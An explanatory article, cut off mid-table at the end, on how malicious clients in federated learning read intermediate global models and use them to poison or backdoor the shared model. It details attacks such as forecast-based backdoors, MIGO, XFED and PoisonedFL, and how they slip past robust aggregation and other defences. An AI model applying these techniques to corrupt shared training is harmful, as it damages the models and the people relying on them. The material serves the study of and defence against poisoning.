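# Clients that see the shared model during federated learning, and the risk that they manipulate it

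## What does a client see in federated learning that a data provider does not?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the many people or organisations that hold them. A central server keeps the shared model, known as the global model, and sends copies to the participants, known as clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data and returns the result. The server merges the results into a new global model and repeats the cycle. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method and its name. The researchers worked at Google and were designing for phones, since what people type and photograph is useful for training and often private. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that by then Google was using the method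 in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its own keyboard and its "Hey Siri" recogniser.

McMahan and his co-workers also expected federated learning to improve security. Data that never reach a data centre cannot leak from one, so the method could reduce risk "by limiting the attack surface to only the device" (the attack surface is the set of points where an intruder can get in). They were thinking of an intruder who wanted the users' data. But clients need the model in order to train it, so the server has to send them the current version every round. A malicious client can read each of these intermediate models (the versions that exist before training ends) and then send back any update it chooses.

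### One round, step by step

At the start of round $t$ the server holds a global model $w_t$, which is a long list of numbers, the parameters. It picks a set $S_t$ of clients and broadcasts $w_t$ to them, together with a program for training it. Client $k$ has $n_k$ training examples. It splits them into small batches and, for each batch $b$, moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the model's error on that batch:

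$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell$ is the error (the "loss"), $\nabla \ell$ is its gradient and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After one or more passes through its data the client has a model of its own, $w_{t+1}^k$. What it reports to the server is the update, the difference $\Delta_t^k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The server weights each update by the client's share of the examples and adds the result to the old model:

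$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n} \Delta_t^k$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that the selected clients hold between them. (McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as a weighted average of the returned models. That comes to the same thing, because the weights add up to one, and it explains the name "federated averaging".)

Federated averaging is an aggregation rule, a formula that combines the clients' updates into one change to the global model. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen platforms from industry and academia. All fourteen still offered federated averaging, and for eleven of them the comparison lists no protection against malicious updates.

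Suppose three hospitals train a model with a single parameter, which now stands at 2.0. Hospital A has 100 patient records, B has 300 and C has 600. After local training A's copy stands at 2.6, B's at 1.8 and C's at 2.3, so the updates are +0.6, −0.2 and +0.3. The server computes

$$2.0 + 0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times (-0.2) + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 2.18$$

and broadcasts 2.18 at the start of the next round. Hospital A can now subtract. The model moved by 0.18, and if A knows that it holds a tenth of the records, it knows that 0.06 of the movement was its own doing and that 0.12 came from the other two together. It cannot tell that B pulled one way and C the other. A real model gives it one such difference for every parameter: even the small digit-recognising network in McMahan and colleagues' experiments had 1,663,370 of them.

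### Handing data over once

If the three hospitals had trained centrally, each would have copied its records to the server and then seen nothing until the owner released a finished model, if it ever did. A hospital that wanted to corrupt the model would have had to choose its false records in advance, without being able to check whether they were working. Avent and colleagues describe a malicious data provider as often limited to supplying poisoned data once, before training begins.

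A data provider who contributes again to the next version of the model gets some feedback, but only as often as new versions are released. Avent and colleagues give order-of-magnitude figures for a federated run on phones, which typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. In each round, the participating clients see the current model and can respond to it.

### The tradeoff and the two powers in it

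Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, called this a "risky design tradeoff". They wrote that clients, who had been passive data providers, "can now observe intermediate model state and contribute arbitrary intermediate values". Ma, Li and colleagues (2019) repeated this almost word for word in *On Safeguarding Privacy and Security in the Framework of Federated Learning*. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020) put the point more sharply in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, writing that federated learning "widens the attack surface" because clients can watch the model and "adaptively contribute arbitrary information".

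That conflicts less than it seems to with McMahan and colleagues' claim that the attack surface shrinks. Keeping the data on the phone removes a target for someone who wants to steal data from the cloud, but it also gives new openings to someone who wants to spoil the model.

The sentence describes two separate powers. The client can read the intermediate models, and it can send anything at all. A month before Fung and colleagues, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gave a more detailed list of what an attacker can do. The attacker controls the training data on a compromised device, controls the training procedure there, can rewrite the finished parameters before submitting them, and can change its local training from round to round. The first three abilities all concern what the client sends. Only the last could benefit from reading the intermediate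 models, and an attacker could change its training every round without reading them.

A client can send any update because the server cannot see how the client made it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that the frameworks of the time did not verify that a client had trained correctly. A client can also raise its weight $n_k/n$ because, as Fung and colleagues noted, it can inflate its count of examples by cloning its own data.

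Poisoning means corrupting a model through what goes into its training. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training examples and lets the ordinary training program turn them into an update. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the update itself. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a recent survey, makes the same distinction. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) use the function $\max(x, y)$ as a toy example to explain why model poisoning is stronger. The function's gradient with respect to $x$ is either 0 or 1, whatever the data, so no false record can make the ordinary training program report a gradient of 50, but an attacker who writes the update directly can report that value.

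Some attackers want the model to fail everywhere, which the literature calls untargeted poisoning. Others plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs containing a trigger chosen by the attacker, while the model works normally on everything else. The trigger can be a mark that the attacker adds to an image or an ordinary feature of the scene. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' examples, the model labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. A client can use the same freedom to manipulate the model for either aim. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards institute NIST, likewise lists model poisoning both among attacks that make a system unusable and among attacks that make it give wrong answers.

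One attacker may also pose as several clients, using false identities that security researchers call sybils. Each sybil's update has its own weight in the average, so in a small experiment by Fung and colleagues, the updates from two sybils outweighed those from the one honest client who held the relevant data.

### Who sees what

The owner of a phone does not normally see intermediate models. Avent and colleagues stress that these models exist only for training and do not produce the suggestions on the screen, which come from a separate, finished model. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that an attacker learns nothing about the model in training by using the keyboard. The attacker has to break into the device, or own it and take control of its software.

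Whoever has that control can read every message from the server, the global model included, but only in the rounds the device joins. It does not see the other clients' updates or their data. From two consecutive global models it can work out the total change, as Hospital A did. If it misses some rounds in between, the subtraction lumps them all together:

$$w_{t+s} - w_t = \sum_{r=t}^{t+s-1} \left( w_{r+1} - w_r \right)$$

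so that its own contribution in round $t$ sits in a sum with the work of $s$ different sets of clients. Avent and colleagues have a name for an attacker in this position, "stale whitebox": it can inspect all the parameters, but of a version that the server has since replaced.

The server sees more than a client does, because it receives the individual updates in every round. This is a privacy problem, since an update can reveal information about the data behind it. The usual remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so each update looks like noise but the random numbers cancel in the sum. The server then learns little more about a round than a client in two successive rounds can find out by subtracting one shared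 model from the next. It can no longer tell a strange update from an ordinary one or trace it to a sender, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed that this made their attack easier. By Chen and colleagues' count, more than half of the industrial platforms do not use secure aggregation.

How much of the training a client sees depends mostly on whether it is cross-device or cross-silo. In cross-device training, the clients are a million to ten billion phones or other small machines, and the server picks about 50 to 5,000 of them for each round. Phones drop out when the battery runs low or the wi-fi fails, and a given phone will probably take part in a training task only once, so it may see only one intermediate model. In cross-silo training, the clients are two to a hundred institutions, such as hospitals or banks. They keep their own records from round to round and most take part every time,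 so a hospital may see the whole series of intermediate models.

Fung and colleagues wrote in their later paper that extra sybils give an attacker more influence but no more information, since each receives the same snapshot of the global model. This is right when all clients join every round. But when the server draws a small sample of clients each round, as it does with phones, each extra sybil gives the attacker another chance to be selected and see the current model. Avent and colleagues say that an attacker with a large pool of devices can keep seeing the current model.

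A client would see much less, and could tamper with much less, if training ran inside a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a processor whose contents the device's owner cannot read and whose code others can verify.

### Static, state-adaptive and defence-aware attackers

A static attacker fixes its plan before training starts and keeps to it. A state-adaptive attacker changes its contributions in response to the intermediate models it sees. A defence-aware attacker knows which defence the server uses and designs its attack to get around it. These types do not form a single scale, because an attacker can know the defence with or without reacting to the model, and examples exist for all four combinations of the two properties.

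| | Does not know the defence | Knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps to a fixed plan** | Mislabels its data once, before training | Mislabels its data once, in an amount chosen to get past the server's aggregation rule (Shejwalkar and colleagues) |
| **Reacts to intermediate models** | Adjusts the size of its updates after checking how far the model has moved | Pushes the current model towards higher error, within limits that the aggregation rule will accept (Shejwalkar and colleagues) |

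The upper right corner, where the attacker is defence-aware but completely static, is the surprising one. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the aggregation rule but never sees the global model's parameters or outputs and cannot alter the updates directly. More mislabelled data does more damage but also produces a larger and more conspicuous update, so the attacker picks an amount that should get past the aggregation rule and then does nothing further.

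*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) describes an attack that belongs in the lower left corner. The attacker controls fake clients and receives the global models like any other client, but does not know which defence the server uses. To make up for this, it pushes the model in one direction, checks later global models to see whether the push got through, and pushes less hard if it did not.

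Papers in this field need careful reading because they use "adaptive" for both properties. Avent and colleagues use it for a client that modifies its updates as training progresses, and a few pages later for attacks that get around methods for filtering out bad data.

A client may read every intermediate model without interfering with the training, perhaps because it only wants to learn something about the other participants. Avent and colleagues call such a client "honest-but-curious". Shejwalkar and colleagues rule out the reverse case, an attacker who adapts its false data during training without seeing the model, because it would have nothing to adapt to. They also assume that anyone able to rewrite updates can see the model, since both require control of the device. That is a fair assumption about phones, but it means that the two abilities nearly always occur together, and an experiment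 with an attacker who has both cannot show which one caused the damage.

### What the server can do with the updates

Plain averaging gives no protection against a client that can send any update. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule that combines the updates linearly tolerates even one such client. ("Byzantine" is the distributed-computing term for a participant whose behaviour is arbitrary.) Such rules fail because the attacker's update enters the sum with some fixed weight, so the attacker can move the sum anywhere by sending a large enough update.

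Robust aggregation is the family of rules designed to limit that effect. Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data train a one-parameter model. Four are honest and send −0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.1, while the fifth sends 30.

| Rule | What the server does | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages all five updates | 6.08 |
| Median | Takes the middle value, separately for each parameter | 0.20 |
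| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter (here one of each) and averages the rest | 0.23 |
| Krum | Keeps the one update that lies nearest to its neighbours | 0.10 |
| Multi-Krum | Averages several updates that lie near their neighbours (here four) | 0.10 |
| Norm bound | Shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit (here 0.5) to that limit, then averages | 0.18 |

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, needs a little more explanation. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious and gives each update $x_j$ a score. In the slightly modified version that *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses, the score is

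$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_j} \lVert x_j - x_i \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}_j$ contains the $n - f$ updates closest to $x_j$, itself included. The lowest score wins. In the example, with $f = 1$, the update 0.1 scores 0.26 and the attacker's 30 scores about 2,658. Multi-Krum uses the same kind of score but keeps more than one update: *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) defines it as the average of the $q$ updates with the smallest scores, so that Krum is the case $q = 1$. For the norm bound, the server multiplies an update $\Delta$ by $\tau / \lVert \Delta \rVert$ whenever its length $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ exceeds the limit $\tau$.

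All of these rules easily handle a value of 30. None of them would detect a malicious client that sent 0.4, because an honest client sent the same value, and the trimmed mean also discards an honest −0.3. Careful attackers are hard to tell apart from honest clients with unusual data. Fung and colleagues noted that median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum protect the model only while the number of malicious clients stays under a known bound. An attacker who can create sybils at will can exceed that bound. Comparing updates also requires the server to see them individually, and ordinary secure aggregation prevents this.

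Differential privacy starts from a different worry, namely what the released models give away about any one client. It is a mathematical limit on how much one participant's data can change what comes out. A randomised training procedure $M$ meets the standard with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two collections of data $X$ and $X'$ that differ only in one client's records, and any set $R$ of possible results,

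$$\Pr[M(X) \in R] \le \delta + e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(X') \in R]$$

Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that an observer can hardly tell whether the client took part. To achieve this, the server shortens long updates, as under a norm bound, adds them up, and then adds random noise to the total before it changes the model. Every intermediate model sent out afterwards contains this noise, so the limit on what an observer can learn applies to a client that watches the training as well as to someone who sees only the final model. Avent and colleagues warn that with a moderate privacy budget and too few participants, the noise can make the model much less accurate.

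## What can a client work out from successive versions of the model?

Hospital A, in the earlier example, took its own part out of the change between two consecutive global models. Any client can do the same with that change, the aggregated update, as long as the server uses federated averaging. Write $a$ for the client's share of the examples, $\Delta_t^m$ for the update it sent in round $t$, and $H_t$ for the combined contribution of all the others. Then

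$$H_t = \sum_{k \neq m} \frac{n_k}{n} \Delta_t^k = (w_{t+1} - w_t) - a\,\Delta_t^m$$

and dividing $H_t$ by $1 - a$ gives the others' average update.

Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data train a model with two parameters. In one round, one of them, the attacker, sends (2, 0), and the model moves from (0, 0) to (0.8, −0.2). The attacker's weight is one fifth, so it caused (0.4, 0) of the movement. The other four caused the remaining (0.4, −0.2), and dividing that by their combined weight of 0.8 gives their average update, (0.5, −0.25). This result is exact if the server averages the updates and the attacker knows its own weight.

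It is still only an average. All four might have sent (0.5, −0.25), or two might have sent (3, −0.25) and the other two (−2, −0.25), and the attacker would receive the same model either way. A client can learn more only if the group is very small. If only two clients train the model, the subtraction gives one of them the other's exact update. All clients but one can likewise recover the remaining client's update by pooling what they sent. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) points out that with more participants, an observer may infer something about the others' data without being able to trace it to a person.

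An attacker also can't tell from the average how much the honest clients disagree. That would be useful to know, because many robust aggregation rules evaluate an update by its distance from the rest. In the second version of the example, the four honest updates are about 2.5 long on average, but the average of the four updates has a length of only 0.56 because their disagreements cancel in the sum. An attacker that took 0.56 as the normal size of an honest update would be much too cautious.

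When a client decides what to send in round $t$, the other clients are still training, so the newest quantity it can compute is $H_{t-1}$. To make use of the subtraction, it has to predict the current round from the last one. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), which proposes a defence called FedMAST, assumes the same limit. Its attacker may know how the defence works and adapt to it, but does not see the current honest updates or the thresholds and history that the server stores.

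### An early attempt at forecasting

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. They trained a small image classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of greyscale images of clothes and shoes in ten classes. In the main experiments, ten clients took part in every round, and one was malicious. The aim was to make the global model label one particular sandal as a sneaker. The malicious client trained its copy of the model towards that answer, then multiplied the resulting update by ten to offset the one-tenth weight the server would give it.

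The basic attack ignored the other nine clients. It worked, but their updates pulled the model away from the attacker's target. In the improved version, the attacker assumed that the others would repeat their last contribution, $\hat{H}_t = H_{t-1}$, and used this forecast in one of two ways. It could start its malicious training from $w_t + \hat{H}_t$, where the model would be after the others' updates, instead of from $w_t$. Or it could train as before and then subtract enough from its own update to cancel the others' expected contribution.

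Cancelling the other clients' updates lowered the attack's success and interfered with the training of the global model. Even a perfect forecast would probably have interfered with training, since cancelling those updates erases a round of honest training. Starting from the forecast position helped the attack. The figures below give the global model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the sandal was a sneaker. In the disguised attack, the client alternated between training towards the false label and training to make its update look honest.

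| Round | Plain attack | Plain attack with forecast | Disguised attack | Disguised attack with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.0 |

The forecast put the disguised attack about one round ahead, so that it reached in round 3 the level it otherwise reached in round 4. The forecast was hardly necessary for the plain attack, which was at 0.99 by round 4 without it.

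These results are only indirect evidence that past updates predict later ones, because Bhagoji and colleagues report how well the attack worked but not how far $\hat{H}_t$ was from the true $H_t$. Prediction was also easier because all the clients drew their data from the same distribution. Updates from hospitals with different patients, or from a new sample of phones each round, would be harder to predict. The comparison may also understate how much an attacker gains from seeing earlier global models. The disguised attack avoided suspicion by keeping its update close to the average of the other clients' updates from the previous round, so even the version without the forecast probably used those models.

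(The formula they print subtracts the attacker's update at full size, without the weight $a$. Taken literally, that would give (−1.2, −0.2) in the five-client example where the right answer is (0.4, −0.2). It comes out right for the plain attack if the symbol means the update before the tenfold enlargement, because the enlargement and the weight of a tenth then cancel.)

### How well does one round predict the next?

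*Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), a survey, argues that a malicious client can forecast the other clients' combined update more accurately as training goes on. Near the end, each client's update changes less and less between rounds, so the malicious client can get a "fairly good estimate" of the others' weighted sum by subtraction. I think this argument is weaker than it looks.

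If the updates shrink towards zero, the differences between them must shrink too, even when one update cannot be used to predict the next. An update of +0.01 and a following update of −0.01 differ by only 0.02, but anyone who used the first to predict the second would get the direction wrong.

The size of honest updates is easier to predict than their direction. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) presents an attack called MIGO that needs only the size, because it keeps malicious updates about as large as honest ones. MIGO estimates this size from a running average of how far the global model moved in recent rounds. Neves found that training honestly on the attacker's own data and measuring the resulting update was inadequate, because clients' data differ and the attacker does not know who else is in the round.

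The attacker's own updates also move the global model, so if the model starts to move less, the honest clients may be sending smaller updates, or the attacker may be, or both. Neves uses the trend over two rounds to separate these cases. If the global model moves less while the attacker's updates are growing, the honest updates are probably getting smaller, and the attacker lowers its estimate.

Neves then checked the estimate against the real updates in a run on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), with one attacker present in every attacked round. After doubling, the estimate generally stayed between the shortest and the longest honest update of the round and followed their gradual decline. That range is fairly wide, and Neves chose the doubling, but this is a direct check, which Bhagoji and colleagues did not report.

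Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, go further and estimate how far honest models lie from one another. Each of their attackers works alone, with nothing but its own device's data and the global models it has received. For every parameter, it lists all the changes so far and takes their median, $\mathrm{med}$, and their typical distance from that median, $\mathrm{mad}$. It then computes

$$\mu = \lVert \mathrm{med} + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{mad} \rVert$$

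and treats $\mu$ as the largest departure from an honest update that should still pass as normal. The multiplier $\lambda$ was 4 in their experiments. They use medians because the model jumps about in early rounds and after a successful attack, and a few extreme changes hardly affect a median. The link between the two quantities is an intuition: after enough rounds, Mouri and colleagues expect the distances between honest models to be comparable to the distances between successive global models. The example with updates of 3 and −2 shows how that can fail when clients disagree strongly, and a generous $\lambda$ leaves some room for the error.

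### Testing the model on chosen inputs

A client can also run the model it receives. If it has been trying to make the model label dogs as trucks, it can show each new global model a set of dog pictures and count how many come back as trucks. For a set $D$ of inputs $x$ with desired answers $\tau$, the score is

$$p_t = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\tau) \in D} \mathbf{1}[f(x; w_t) = \tau]$$

where $f(x; w_t)$ is the model's answer and the bracket counts 1 when that answer is the desired one. A rise in $p_t$ after the client's contribution suggests that the contribution took hold. The client needs no estimate of the other updates, and it does not have to know its weight or the server's aggregation rule.

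An attack's effect is sometimes obvious from one version of the model to the next. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, one attacker selected in a single round could bring the global model to 100% accuracy on the hidden task. Slower attacks are harder to see, and the model's confidence is then a better guide than its final answer. In Bhagoji and colleagues' disguised attack without the forecast, confidence in the false label rose from 0.17 to 0.34 to 0.88 over three rounds, so a client that tracked it could have seen progress early.

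Neves tracked accuracy on hidden tasks when one malicious client among 1,000 took part in about 15 of 1,000 rounds. Accuracy rose slightly each time the client took part, then fell while only honest clients were training. The fall was largest when the honest clients held correctly labelled examples of the targeted images. By the end, accuracy on the three tasks tested was between 79% and 97%. Neves could plot every round, but the client would have seen only about 15 points on that curve. Since it receives the model before it contributes, it would mostly have seen the accuracy after each fall and missed the rise before it.

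To judge whether its contribution changed the model, a client needs a baseline test from before it contributed. Neves found that accuracy on some hidden tasks was above 60% at the start of the attack, possibly because the model had already learned most of the features involved. A model that has never been trained on images of dogs may classify one as a cat without anyone's interference, and a client that first tested the model after contributing could wrongly conclude that it had caused the error. Accuracy also fluctuates as different honest clients take part, so Neves averaged five readings when measuring how long a backdoor lasted.

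A low score is also ambiguous, because the server may have filtered the update out, or it may have accepted the update and honest clients' training may then have undone it. *BaFFLe* (2020) notes that in the first rounds the model changes so sharply that a backdoor disappears within one round. It also proposes a defence that uses the same access to the model. In every round, some clients inspect the updated global model for suspicious predictions and report to the server.

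Comparing two versions' answers can also reveal something about the data added between them. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019) calls someone who does this a "snapshot attacker". The attacker only needs to query the two versions, not read their parameters.

### What makes the inferences less reliable

**Missed rounds.** When a client last took part in round $t'$, Bhagoji and colleagues spread the total movement since then evenly over the rounds in between. With the weight written in, their forecast becomes

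$$\hat{H}_t = \frac{w_t - w_{t'} - a\,\Delta_{t'}^m}{t - t'}$$

This assumes that the others contributed the same amount every time. If they raise a parameter by 0.4 in one round and lower it by 0.4 in the next, the client sees no change. Bhagoji and colleagues acknowledge that long absences make the estimate difficult. They also attacked a system in which the server drew ten of 100 clients per round, but they do not report separately how the forecast performed there. A phone that takes part only once has no earlier model to subtract, but it can still test the one it receives.

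**Unknown weights.** If a client with weight $a$ believes its weight is $\hat{a}$, its estimate of $H_t$ is off by $(a - \hat{a})\Delta_t^m$. Suppose the attacker in the five-client example thinks there are ten clients. It then attributes only (0.2, 0) of the movement to itself and concludes that the others' updates averaged (0.67, −0.22), when they actually averaged (0.5, −0.25). This error is tolerable, but it grows with the size of the attacker's update. If the attacker had sent (20, 0), the same mistake would have shifted its estimate of $H_t$ by 2 in the first parameter, five times the others' real contribution of 0.4. An attacker that sends an update of zero can work out the exact direction of the others' average update, whatever its own weight, and is unsure only of the length.

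Xie and colleagues work around this for an attacker who knows neither the weights nor the aggregation rule. They rescale the attacker's last update to the length of the global model's movement, subtract it from that movement, and keep only the relative sizes of what remains. The result can be crude. In the five-client example it is about (−0.02, −0.20) before the relative sizes are taken, suggesting that the other clients hardly changed the first parameter, although they moved it twice as far as the second.

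**Robust aggregation.** The subtraction is valid only for a weighted sum, which neither the median nor Krum produces. In the earlier example with five clients and one parameter, the four honest clients averaged 0.1 and the attacker sent 30. Under the median, the model moves by 0.20. An attacker that assumed plain averaging would conclude that the others had sent $(5 \times 0.20 - 30)/4 = -7.25$ on average. That figure is absurd, so the attacker can infer that something stopped its update. It cannot easily tell which defense did so, because Krum and the norm bound would have led to almost the same figure.

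Krum can show a client more than averaging does, since it adds a single client's update to the model. In one of Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments with ten clients, Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. In those rounds the attacker could have recognised its own update in the model's change, which would have confirmed its success but told it nothing about the other clients. In the remaining 14 rounds the model changed by exactly one honest client's update.

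**Server-side momentum.** Some servers carry part of each round's movement over into the next, to smooth the training. If $g_t$ is the average update in round $t$ and $\beta$ is the fraction carried over, then

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = g_t + \beta\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

If $\beta = 0.9$ and the clients' combined update is 1.0 in one round and zero in the next, the model moves by 1.0 and then by 0.9. A client that did not know about the momentum would think the other clients were still pushing hard in the second round. It might also mistake the lingering effect of its own earlier update for the effect of theirs. A client that knows $\beta$ and has three consecutive global models can rearrange the equation to remove the effect of momentum.

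**Added noise.** Suppose the server adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each parameter of the average in the five-client example. The attacker's estimate of (0.5, −0.25) then has a standard error of about 0.63 in each parameter and is close to useless. Noise obscures quantities that pool many parameters less. Across a million parameters, independent noise adds a nearly constant amount to the squared length of the movement, and a client that knows the noise level can subtract it. Noise is also less effective at hiding the result of a test on chosen inputs, because the server has to keep the model accurate enough to be useful. When Neves attacked a server that limited the length of updates and added noise, accuracy on the three hidden tasks still peaked between 97% and 100%, high enough for any client that tested the model to notice.

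### Why secure aggregation does not narrow the view

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but a client can still subtract its own contribution from the change between two global models. This requires only the two models, the client's own update and its weight, all of which remain visible to the client. The client can also run the model on chosen inputs, because the server still sends out a readable model each round.

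It may even make the subtraction more reliable. The ordinary protocol rules out Krum and the median, so the server has to use the weighted sum, for which the subtraction is exact.

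## How does feedback help a client to degrade the model?

A client that wants the model to fail on every kind of input can use the shared model to decide which way to push the parameters, how hard to push, or both. Choosing the most damaging update for the current round, then planning again after seeing the next global model, works badly against robust aggregation because the attacker's later updates undo much of what its earlier ones achieved.

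### Why attacks planned round by round cancel out

Xie and colleagues measured the effect on two older attacks. In each round, the Fang attack, which Minghong Fang and three co-workers published in 2020, looks for the updates that move the server's result furthest from what the honest clients alone would have produced. MPAF, which Cao and Gong introduced in 2022, pushes the current model towards another model with random parameters. In the test, clients trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with one fake client for every five honest ones. The server combined their updates using the trimmed mean. The Fang attacker even saw every honest client's model before choosing its own updates.

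Xie and colleagues counted the parameters that each fake client pushed in opposite directions in consecutive rounds. Under the Fang attack, about 10% of parameters changed direction during most of the first 1,000 rounds, and the global model made many errors. The rate then climbed above 40% for roughly the last 1,500 rounds, and the model recovered. Under MPAF, the rate was above 35%. An attacker that chose every direction at random in each round would reach 50%.

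Flips are costly because steps in one direction add up, while steps in changing directions mostly cancel. Suppose the attacker shifts a parameter by $a$ in each of $n$ rounds, and the direction reverses from one round to the next with probability $\varphi$. After many rounds the parameter typically lies at a distance of about

$$a\sqrt{n\,\frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi}}$$

from where it started. With $a = 0.01$ and $n = 1{,}000$, that is 0.95 if the direction flips 10% of the time and 0.39 if it flips 40% of the time. A parameter that never flips moves by 10. (Real parameters do not all flip equally often, and honest clients pull the model back, so the formula only illustrates the size of the loss.)

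Xie and colleagues attribute the flips in direction to planning each round separately. The flips probably arise differently in the two attacks. Near the end of training, the honest clients' average update is small and often changes sign, so the direction that opposes it changes too. MPAF multiplies its updates by a million, so a parameter can overshoot its random target, and the next update pushes it back. In both attacks, the attacker reverses itself because it bases each update's direction on the latest state of the training.

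### One direction, kept to the end

Xie and colleagues presented an attack without this flaw, PoisonedFL, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2025, more than a year after they first posted it. Before the attack begins, the attacker draws +1 or −1 at random for every parameter. This list of signs, $s$, stays the same throughout. The aim is to move the final model as far as possible from the initial one in the direction that $s$ prescribes:

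$$\max \lVert w_T - w_0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign}(w_T - w_0) = s$$

A random direction is good enough because a network's accuracy depends on a precise combination of parameter values. When Xie and colleagues moved an accurate model far enough in a random direction, its answers became little better than guesses. The attacker therefore needs no data and no knowledge of what the model is for. Six random draws of $s$ worked about equally well on CIFAR-10.

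An attacker that pushes the model in the same direction every round can also get past a rule that rejects extreme values. In the earlier example with five clients and one parameter, the honest clients sent −0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, whose median is 0.15. Adding the attacker's 30 raised the median to 0.20, and −30 would have lowered it to 0.10, so the attacker can shift the result by only 0.05 per round, however large its update. These shifts accumulate if it sends the same value every round, until the honest clients' corrections balance them. They would cancel if it alternated between the two values.

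Each fake client sends the update

$$\lambda_t\, v_t \odot s, \qquad \lambda_t = c_t\, \lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The list $v_t$ holds the relative sizes of the changes, which come from the rough subtraction described in the previous section. They make the fake update resemble an honest one in which parameters change a lot and which hardly at all. The length $\lambda_t$ follows the global model's last movement, on the reasoning that a server that has just made a large change will probably accept another. The attacker adjusts the multiplier $c_t$ according to whether its earlier updates seem to have had any effect.

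### How the attacker tells that the push is getting through

Every so often, the attacker compares the current global model with an older one, about 50 rounds back in the experiments. It counts the parameters that have moved in the direction $s$ prescribes. Call this number $X$ and the total number of parameters $d$. If the server has filtered out all the malicious updates, only honest clients have moved the model. Their updates have nothing to do with $s$, so each parameter has an even chance of matching, and $X$ follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $d$ tosses of a fair coin:

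$$X \sim \mathrm{Bin}(d, \tfrac{1}{2})$$

The calculation is valid even though a network's parameters depend on one another, because the randomness comes from the attacker's own draw of $s$.

For a model with a million parameters, the expected count is 500,000 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{d}/2 = 500$. By chance alone, the count exceeds the expectation by 2.33 standard deviations or more only 1% of the time. The threshold at the 1% level is therefore

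$$500{,}000 + 2.33 \times 500 = 501{,}165$$

which is 50.12% of the parameters. An agreement of 50.12% is thus enough to tell the attacker that it is having an effect. With 100 parameters it would need 63 matches. Large models make the test very sensitive: the push has to decide the direction of only about 2,300 parameters in a million, if the rest match by chance.

If the count passes the threshold, the attacker leaves $c_t$ unchanged. If the count falls short, the attacker concludes that a defence has been rejecting its updates and makes them smaller. The test is lenient because an attack can pass it while doing almost no damage. A low count is also as ambiguous as a low score on chosen inputs. Honest clients may have undone a push that the server accepted, in which case the attacker makes its updates smaller even though no defence rejected them. The binomial formula is exact only until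 the server accepts the first push. After that, honest clients who repair the damage move the model against $s$, which lowers the agreement.

None of this seems to have hindered the attack much. Xie and colleagues report that, on one dataset, agreement between the model's total movement and $s$ ranged from 94.93% to 100% across six defences.

### What the attack did to the models

Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 honest clients and added 240 fake ones, equal to 20% of the honest clients. The server drew 10% of all clients in each round, so a typical round had about 144 participants, 24 of them fake. With that many fake participants, the attacker saw practically every global model. Training ran for thousands of rounds on each of five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, FEMNIST (handwritten characters in 62 classes) and Purchase (shopping records in 100 classes).

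The experiments covered plain averaging and eight defences, including Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the norm bound. With FLTrust, the server computes its own update from a small clean dataset and gives more weight to client updates that resemble it. FLAME groups the clients' models by direction and discards suspicious groups. FLCert trains a separate model on each of ten groups of clients and combines the models' predictions by vote. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round.

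The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the final model got wrong. The comparison included seven rival attacks, five of which had the advantage of access to every honest client's update.

| Dataset and defence | No attack | Best rival attack | PoisonedFL |
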